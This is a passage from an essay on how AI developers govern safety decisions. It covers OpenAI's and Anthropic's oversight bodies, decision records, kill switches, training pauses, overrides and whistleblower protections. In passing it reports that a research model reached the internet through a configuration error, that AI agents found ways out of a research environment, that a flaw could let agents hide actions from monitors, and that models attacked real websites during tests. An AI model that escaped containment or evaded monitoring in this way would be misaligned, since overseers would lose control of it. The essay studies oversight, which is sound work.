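The Safety and Security Committee had an obvious conflict of interest when it began in May 2024, because Altman was a member. So were several employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. That September, Altman left and Zico Kolter became chair. OpenAI's announcement named three other members: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. OpenAI may have changed the other members since then.

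Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) confirmed that he would also serve on the committee. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is a sensible way to judge the committee too.

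Since a restructuring in 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company that sells ChatGPT, and each has its own board. According to the Italian news site TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), the foundation made Paul Christiano a director but gave him only a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. Kolter has had a similar arrangement since the restructuring, when most of the foundation's other directors sat on both boards.

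This overlap matters because a director on both boards may approve a revenue plan and then review the safety of the product it depends on. An observer hears about the plan but doesn't vote on it, so he gets much of a director's information with less of the commercial responsibility. But he can't vote against a company board decision that he thinks is dangerous. A full check of his independence would also cover any OpenAI shares he kept from his time as an employee.

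The committee is more independent of the chief executive than the advisory group is, but most of its information comes from the people it oversees. Christiano's expertise should make the committee harder to mislead, because he is more likely to notice what a report leaves out.

### Anthropic's trust, before and after the listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic thought this wasn't enough, because the structure lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors but doesn't review launches.

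Under the original design, the Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust elects four of them. When Anthropic announced an earlier trustee appointment, it explained that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, as do members of OpenAI's advisory group, but OpenAI's chief executive or a designee decides which of the group's members stay.

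*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found that by early October the Trust had filled only three of the four board seats it elects. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders, who are outside investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the vacant seat, so it had lost the majority through its own delay.

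Trustees' independence also depends on whether they can later work for the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for an executive job has something to lose by opposing the people who would hire him. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before joining the company would remove this concern.

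Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Trust still elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for the sale, describes a special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. If the founders agree, they can fill all three seats, and the outside investors who used to elect one of those directors can't stop them.

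The listing did not make the Trust more dependent on shareholders, because public investors can outvote neither the Trust nor the founders. But the founders run the company, so a safety review most needs to be independent of them. It is also uncertain whether the Trust's majority is secure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the rules for one of its seats are more complicated than for the rest. Without that seat, the Trust would have three of the seven directors and lose its majority.

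The Trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

Because the Trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its rules, including one that requires independent directors to handle board nominations. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee, according to a Reuters article in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The Trust exists partly to oversee management, so it is odd that its control of the board lets an executive help choose board candidates.

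Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing its members, both elected by the Trust, were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how regulators test dangerous products, but neither man is an AI researcher. By late October the Trust had no AI researchers either. Its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Christiano was one of the first five trustees, but he left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems a fair description of both its membership and its powers.

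The table compares the three bodies on the parts of the list for which the public evidence is clearest.

| What to check | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | The chief executive or a designee | The foundation's side, not the chief executive | Existing trustees, in consultation with the company |
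| Term | One year, renewable by leadership | None set in the framework | One year |
| Shares in the company | No rule in the framework | No rule in the framework | None |
| Access | Test and safeguard reports for each covered launch | Reports on demand | Advance notice of certain major actions |
| Opening a case unasked | Partly, through extra testing | Yes, it can review decisions | No launch cases; it acts by choosing directors |

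The advisory group is the least independent of the review bodies, although it knows the most about each model. The Trust, which is the furthest from management, knows the least about any particular launch.

### Three lines and internal audit

Banks and many other large companies separate the people who take risks from the people who check those risks. They usually follow the "three lines" model, which is maintained by a professional association, the Institute of Internal Auditors.

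The first line is the staff who run the business and take its risks. In the invented company, these are the product team and the engineers who built the filter. The second line is specialists who set standards, help the first line and challenge its decisions, as safety staff do. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two do what they claim. They don't build products or approve launches, and their head reports to the directors so that management can't suppress a finding.

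A review body that decides or advises on launches belongs in the second line, because it takes part in the decision. It would be a poor judge of whether its own process works, but an internal auditor could test this with a small sample. Suppose a company released 200 models and updates last year, and staff skipped the required review for 20 of them. An auditor who checked the review records for 20 of the 200, picked at random, would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If she did, she could then check all 200.

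An audit of this kind might have caught the GPT-4 test on Bing users in India, but only afterwards. It would be less useful for judging the quality of a review. An auditor can easily check whether the body received a report on time, but may be unable to tell whether a test on 40 volunteers justified its conclusion. OpenAI's framework provides for regular outside audits of its security controls, but it doesn't mention an internal audit of the advisory group's reviews.

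The three lines model doesn't guarantee that anyone listens to risk, compliance and audit staff. After the financial crisis of 2008, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that these staff had lacked the status to challenge colleagues on the front line.

### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI changed the position of its second line twice in the summer of 2026, and disputes one of the reports about these changes. In July it merged its safety organisation back into research, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left at the same time. A research executive now presumably has authority over the safety organisation's priorities and promotions. That executive would also oversee research teams that want to train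 and test models quickly, and so would be in charge of both sides in disputes about monitoring or internal use.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and had given its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by that date. TNW conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

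The two accounts agree that different people are responsible for different subjects, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. The reporting line is a better guide to that than what OpenAI calls the arrangement. The biology lead is still in the second line if she answers to Jain and Jain can protect her from the managers of the product she assesses. If those managers set her deadlines and write her performance review, she has moved to the first line.

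OpenAI had done something similar before. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work and that the company had consolidated governance under the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, and about five months later he moved to work on AI that improves itself. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led the team from July 2024, had lasted less than a year. OpenAI had reassigned his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Such short tenures make it hard for a head of preparedness to build the authority to refuse a launch, even if each move had a good reason.

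OpenAI called the July changes streamlining. TNW also offers a more favourable reading, in which warnings sent to a central team may be filed away and the people closest to the models often don't write the assessments. A biologist who sits beside the engineers can object to a design before they build it, which is usually easier than objecting five days before launch.

Elon Musk goes further, saying that safety is everyone's job and that separate safety departments have no real power. The banking commission's findings partly support him. A department that can't stop anything may reassure outsiders and give engineers an excuse to stop worrying.

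But this is an argument for giving the department more power, and Musk draws the opposite conclusion. In the invented company, everyone could care about safety while each engineer assumed that a colleague had tested the filter again after the second repair, so somebody still has to be responsible for checking. American airlines must employ a director of safety, and this doesn't relieve the pilots of their duty. Musk's view also doesn't deal with conflicts of interest. A product lead whose bonus depends on Tuesday's launch may care about safety as much as anyone and still be the wrong person to decide whether 40 volunteers were enough.

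### Is distance worth the loss of knowledge?

Employees know more about a model than outsiders do, but are less free to object to it. For example, Meta's own staff approved the chatbot rulebook, although all of them could read what it permitted. OpenAI's directors had the standing to object to the GPT-4 test in India, but Altman hadn't told them about it.

A review body must notice a problem and then be willing to press its objection, and a rough calculation suggests how the two might combine. Suppose a review body of employees notices 90 per cent of serious problems but presses its objection to the chief executive in only 40 per cent of those cases, because its members fear for their careers. It then raises 36 per cent of all serious problems. If a committee of outside directors notices only 30 per cent of the problems but presses its objection in 90 per cent of those cases, it raises 27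 per cent.

If the employees could tell the committee in confidence what they had found, and did so for 70 per cent of the problems they noticed, the committee would hear about 63 per cent of all serious problems. It would press its objection on about 57 per cent, much more than either body manages alone.

The percentages are guesses, and the result depends mostly on how often employees confide in the committee. If they pass on less than about 44 per cent of what they notice, the committee raises fewer problems this way than the employees would have raised by themselves. In the surveys at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, far fewer than 44 per cent of staff would use the formal dissent procedure for a safety concern. Talking privately is easier than filing a formal dissent, so the share who would confide in a committee might well be higher, but nobody has measured it at an AI developer.

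The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Outsiders who don't understand a test may object to a safe model, and employees who have lost an argument with their manager may present the dispute to the directors as a safety problem. A committee with one or two technical members could resolve many of these cases. Directors without that expertise would need their own advisers and a budget that the chief executive can't cut.

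For the invented company, most of the useful changes are small. The chief executive could still choose most of the review body's members from her own staff, because they know the models. The directors could approve the appointments, give members fixed three-year terms, and forbid managers to give them lower performance ratings because of their votes. The body could have direct access to the test results and the right to open a case. The junior evaluator who ran the volunteer test could meet the directors' committee twice a year without her manager present.

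## What should be written down, and who may read it?

If the junior evaluator tells the directors about the launch dispute and her manager later remembers it differently, the directors need a written record to check. Helen Toner could check Altman's account against the Deployment Safety Board's approvals, but a list of approvals shows only what a board decided. To judge whether it decided well, a reader also needs the exact question, the evidence, the reasons and the losing side's best argument.

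Each side should write down its own position, since whoever wins a dispute will probably summarise the loser's case badly. The record should also name the person who accepted the residual risk, so that reviewers know whom to question about it later.

### A record of the launch dispute

Suppose mediation at the invented company fails on Friday and the three-member panel rules on Monday. The panel's record could fit on one page.

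| Entry | Monday's record |
|---|---|
| Question | May the model launch on Tuesday with biology answers on? Do the extra safeguards apply, and if so, does the filter work "reliably"? |
| Evidence | 11 of 20 volunteers passed with the model and 7 of 20 without it. The gain is 20 points, with a 95 per cent range of −10 to +50. Testers got past the filter twice in a week, and engineers repaired both holes. |
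| Safety staff's position | "Two holes in a week probably means more. We put the chance that a month of attacks finds a third at 70 per cent." |
| Product team's position | "The test doesn't show that the model crosses the threshold, and both holes are closed. We put the chance of a third at 20 per cent." |
| Ruling | The model may launch on Tuesday with biology answers off. |
| Reasons | The safeguards apply unless testing rules out a gain of 25 points, and this test doesn't. Nobody has attacked the filter since the second repair. |
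| Dissent | One panel member: "A range that includes zero shows nothing. We are adding a rule that the framework doesn't contain." A test engineer notes that she trusts the second repair less than the first. |
| Conditions | Biology answers stay off until testers have attacked the repaired filter for two weeks and the panel has read the results. |
| Residual risk accepted by | The chief executive, by name, at 4.30 p.m. on Monday. She did not override the ruling. |
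| Reopen if | A larger test puts the top of the range below 25 points, or users get biology answers despite the switch. |

The product team can see in the last row what would change the ruling. If the team paid for the test with 120 more volunteers, the measured gain would have to be below about 10 points.

The company can use the two percentages to find out later who judged the filter better. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If testers find a third hole, the safety staff score 0.09 and the product team 0.64. If they don't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.04. One launch is weak evidence, but after 20, a team that always exaggerates would have a visibly bad average.

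The record leaves out what each team offered on Friday, to keep the mediation confidential.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the relevant reports to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI doesn't promise to record the views of members who disagreed with the chair, or the chief executive's reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

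For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for the launch, though it may shorten or redact this to protect safety or intellectual property. If the chief executive had overruled the group, the published reasoning could be accurate and still leave out the group's objection. An employee who asked for the summary should be able to see the objection. Staff outside the group may therefore be most likely to learn of an override from the summaries, but only if someone thinks to ask for them.

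OpenAI's newer framework, the one for regulators, covers something like the last row of the invented record. When OpenAI records why it accepts a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of severe, large-scale harm), it includes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it commits to updating its report if something materially undermines the justification, such as further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident.

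It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. One permitted reason for skipping an update is that OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models quickly could use that exception often, although each new model in scope would need its own report.

Anthropic's directors see more of the argument. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' dangers, its safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and this feedback, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They must send their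 decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A researcher's objection should reach the directors even if the executives rejected it. The directors and trustees also have to approve the report themselves if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the feedback or to answer each objection. A Risk Report covers many models and appears on its own schedule, so a five-day dispute might get a sentence in it months later, or nothing. But Anthropic must revisit certain decisions to use models internally between reports, discussing how it made them and whether they still look reasonable in light of new information.

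A Risk Report is a weak safeguard because it doesn't automatically hold up a release. This may make its writers more honest, since they have less reason to play down a danger when reporting it won't delay a colleague's launch.

### Has a developer published its own dissent?

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly undermines the work of the people who rely on it. It published the report with critical reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote that the report's core team largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern in them. It thought more time might have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

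This is the clearest public example of internal dissent at a developer, because outsiders can read the critics' own argument. But the dispute was about how well a report had assessed a risk, and no product team was waiting for a launch date.

Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the draft of the August 2026 Risk Report. The resulting text, which Anthropic published, describes the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing both ways.

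That is a model's summary of a human argument, produced after 24 minutes of work. Readers don't learn who the senior people were or what they thought. The review also says one section is more reassuring than the full record supports, and objects that Anthropic entirely redacted an important incident that it could have described in outline. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and deserves credit for printing them, but a paragraph from each side of the dispute would have told readers more.

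No developer appears to have published the opposing arguments of its product team and safety staff over a contested launch.

### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered by its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025. The report must justify accepting the model's risks, list the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outside advice informed the decision. OpenAI's promise to record such conditions closely matches the second requirement.

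Companies that sign must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, and keep detailed documentation of a model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after it goes on the European market. The records remain useful even if the model is replaced within months, because staff move on quickly too. After the turnover at the top of OpenAI's Preparedness team, for example, anyone investigating an old launch there can't count on finding the people who remember it.

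The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: overseeing how the company handles it, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The company then assigns these to its directors, executives, operational teams and, if it has them, auditors. The AI Office should be able to see from this whose job it was to manage a risk, but not necessarily who made a particular decision to accept it. Under the chapter, companies should also let staff challenge decisions about risk, but they aren't specifically required to record the losing side's case.

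### What if a court reads it?

A company's lawyers may well advise it to write less, because the opposing side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents. If the model in the invented record later helped someone make a pathogen, a jury could read that the company's engineer had distrusted the second repair. Meta's messages about parental controls became evidence in much this way. Staff who expect a hostile lawyer to read their words may also soften them without being asked.

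In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, the court heard that the company had trained employees to add lawyers to sensitive emails and had set internal chats to delete after 24 hours by default. Judge Amit Mehta declined to penalise Google for this in his 2024 ruling, but wrote that he was taken aback by how far it went to avoid a paper trail.

Copying a lawyer on a record also protects it less than people tend to assume. American courts protect confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A launch review doesn't become legal advice because a lawyer received it. If a record qualifies, the company may lose the protection by showing it to an auditor or regulator, so the records that are safest in court are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

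Staff write things down even without a formal record. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring did so by email, and executives replied in writing. A formal record with a space for the executives' reasons would have helped the company if they had better reasons than the schedule, and having to fill it in might have made them reconsider if they didn't.

The objection still has some force. A company that received a written warning and ignored it looks worse in court than one that never received any, so executives have a reason to discourage warnings. No one knows how much this affects what people write at AI developers.

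A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals keep certain analyses of medical errors out of most lawsuits when they share those analyses with designated safety organisations. Patients can still obtain their medical records. Legislators could protect AI developers' reviews of past mistakes in a similar way. Protecting the launch record itself would be a bad idea, because people harmed by a model would lose the best evidence of what the company knew.

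### What records have been good for

Anthropic has already found a serious mistake with the help of records. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers.

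The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them. A model flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also corrected its February Risk Report, in which it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It could identify the omission because the report described what the company had considered.

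Learning from a record can lead a company to loosen its rules. Anthropic (2026) still includes on its page of policy updates a 2024 list of instances where it had fallen short of its own rules. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but it is also convenient for a company that has just missed a deadline. Because Anthropic published both the lapse and its response, outsiders can dispute its conclusion.

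A record also gives outside reviewers something specific to examine. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of automating AI research, and published its original review and an updated one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the models did so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests were no longer informative. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell how little evidence is behind it.

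Without such a record, outsiders have to ask the company what happened. After Anthropic's models attacked real websites during cybersecurity tests, the office of Representative Greg Casar of Texas released a follow-up letter to the company. The letter asks whether anyone at Anthropic or the security firm Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic's previous reply had not addressed these questions.

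For dissenters, the most useful part of a record may be the date. If the test engineer objected on Monday and received a poor performance review in March, her note shows which came first. It doesn't prove retaliation, and it also identifies her to her manager as the person who objected. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, though that gives an engineer little protection if only three people worked on the repair. The company must document each report and what it found. It gives the board quarterly updates, which include reports it couldn't substantiate.

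### Who should read what?

Publishing the whole invented record would be unsafe, because the engineer's full note might tell someone trying to make a pathogen how to get past the second repair. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the information.

| Reader | What they should see |
|---|---|
| Staff on the case and the review body | The full record and the test results |
| Other employees | The ruling, reasons, conditions and dissent, without methods of attack or the names of junior staff |
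| Directors | The full record, including any override, before the launch if possible |
| Regulators and outside auditors | The full record, test results and logs, under a duty of confidentiality |
| The public | The question, a summary of the evidence, the ruling and reasons, who accepted the risk, and whether anyone dissented and on what grounds |

Directors need to see the dissent most, because they can still act on it. The public doesn't need the engineer's name but should know that one of the three panel members disagreed, and why. A company that published only the ruling would make a close decision look unanimous.

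Anthropic divides its readers in a similar way. Until July 2026, its policy required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. The company now promises unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and gives other staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. It says some information is too sensitive to share with all of a growing workforce. That is sensible, but it also means fewer people can notice if the public version is misleading.

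In the public version of a report, Anthropic discloses each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. For a report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic made the redacted text available to its Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. It said it would ask all reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

Length can also make information hard to find. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the 186-page August report is rough to get through. He praises Anthropic for disclosing alarming things it didn't have to, but only on the assumption that it isn't silently leaving out the worst. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have tested that assumption by asking for an outside review, but it had not done so by then.

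In the invented company, the chief executive's office would probably write the public summary, and it has an interest in making Monday's decision look easy. The panel member who dissented could read the summary before publication and have the right to add one sentence if the summary misrepresents the disagreement.

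## What makes a decision binding in practice?

In the invented dispute, the release is a scheduled job that will run on Tuesday morning with biology answers turned on unless an engineer changes the settings. The panel's written ruling doesn't change them, so if nobody sends it to her, the company will violate the ruling by accident.

### Permission to launch

A company can build the review board's approval into its release software. The board's chair would sign an electronic permit for one version of the model with particular settings, and the software would block any launch without a matching permit. If the permit covered a model with biology answers turned off, for example, turning them on would require a new one. The engineers who maintain the software could still bypass this check, so a bypass should require two people and automatically alert the directors. The company can test the system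 by trying to launch a harmless dummy model without a permit.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar system for its research called Control Room, a central service that tracks research jobs and can stop them. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks that the ID is still authorised before producing any output. If a researcher or a monitoring system cancels the job, output stops within 35 seconds.

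If OpenAI's Control Room breaks down, no job gets any output. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that this rule already applied to frontier research and that OpenAI was extending it to the rest. The company also checks for models running outside the system, because the system is of little use if people can bypass it.

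The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. So when people make the decision, the process could take an hour, and the switch accounts for about 1 per cent of that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of the alerts were false.

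The August procedure sensibly lets staff on duty stop the activity without first showing that it is dangerous. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing, by contrast, had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

How strict a safety case requirement is depends on who approves the case. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement-learning runs call for several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each run, and each of them should be able to veto it. The managers in charge of a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A research executive is unlikely to veto her own project, so the head of safety's veto probably matters most.

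The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal use or release. If OpenAI follows them, its head of safety will have more formal power over these training runs than over launches, where the Safety Advisory Group can only advise.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, and the two cases show how a large developer issues and lifts a stop order.

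After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

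A separate finding about Astra led to another stop. On the night of 6 August, staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The next day, the company said it was pausing internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

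The Astra pause followed from a rule OpenAI had put in its Preparedness Framework 16 months earlier, and it began within about a day of the finding. The two-week pause seems to have been management's own choice. Executives deserve credit for that choice, but they made it after an attack that had alarmed everyone. The two employees who had asked for better monitoring months before had no rule to cite, and executives turned them down.

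OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. On 1 September, it wrote that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, using the words "we believe" without naming the person or body that had decided this. It released the model two days later, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), so outsiders who disagreed had two days to object.

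The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment. The agents found several ways out, and engineers closed them.

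By 22 October, OpenAI had been training again for three weeks. That day, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

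A stop order should specify the condition for lifting it and who will check that condition. That person shouldn't be waiting to resume the work. Stopping should be easier than restarting. In the invented company, any employee on duty could halt the model, but only the panel could turn biology answers back on.

The panel also needs to know that its conditions still hold a week after launch. An automatic test could send the released model 300 harmless biology questions a day. If a fault let 1 per cent of such questions through, one day of testing would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

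### Rules for an override

Suppose the chief executive overrides Monday's ruling at 4.30 p.m. and the full launch goes ahead at 9 the next morning. She signs the override, gives her reasons and emails the directors. They then have 16 and a half hours, mostly overnight, to read the record, contact each other and act.

The directors need time to act as well as notice of an override. If an override took effect only after 72 hours, the invented company would lose about $13 million in delayed sales, at $30 million a week. That is a lot for a routine disagreement but little compared with a $10 billion failure. The delay would also discourage the chief executive from overriding the panel when her case was weak. The urgent repairs described earlier would be exempt.

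The company must also decide what happens if the directors don't reply. If silence blocks the launch, one absent director may delay a release that nobody opposes. If silence permits it, directors can avoid responsibility by not replying. It seems reasonable to let most overrides take effect after 72 hours without a reply, but to require a vote for a model that has reached the highest capability threshold. OpenAI's framework has neither rule.

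An executive can also get the result of an override without issuing one, by replacing a panel member, classifying the model as a minor update that needs no review, or changing the capability threshold. If she does any of these during an open dispute, the directors should receive the same notice as they would for an override.

### Reporting a breach

If a product engineer quietly turns biology answers back on in the second week, the review body may learn of it only from a colleague. That colleague needs somewhere to report it and some confidence that she won't lose her job for doing so.

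The threat of losing money can keep staff silent even after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from those terms. The threat alone may have been enough to silence someone with a few million dollars in shares.

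California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected some staff at frontier model developers from retaliation since 1 January 2026. It covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act, and report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

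Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the two OpenAI employees had sent their warnings about monitoring through such a channel, the directors should have heard of them within about three months.

The evaluator who ran the volunteer test would probably qualify for this protection, but the product engineer's colleague might not if her job has nothing to do with safety. California has a general law protecting employees who report illegal conduct, but breaking a company's own ruling isn't always illegal. Protection also depends on what the employee reports. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single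 incident. An employee who thought that a companion chatbot was harming teenagers would need some other protection. The act also doesn't specifically protect employees for talking to journalists, which is how many of the disputes at OpenAI became public.

Even a good law works slowly. An employee may spend two years in court before she wins her case, and the experience of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that her colleagues will remember those two years.

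### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, so state officials have some authority over it. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for safety commitments.

Under these agreements, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees safety in the development and release of models. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This largely answers whether the committee can delay a launch without the full board, which OpenAI's earlier announcement had left unclear. The agreements also require the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions.

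The committee therefore has a veto that the chief executive can't remove by rewriting the Preparedness Framework. But releases don't have to wait for its approval, so a launch goes ahead if the committee doesn't hear of a problem in time.

There appears to be no public case of the committee halting a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody has said publicly that the committee ordered it to. If the committee cleared GPT-6 Astra before its September release, that shows at most that it reviewed the model, not what would happen if it disagreed with the chief executive. An unused veto may still influence executives, who might delay a model themselves rather than have the directors do it, but outsiders can't tell whether this is happening or the committee just agrees to everything.

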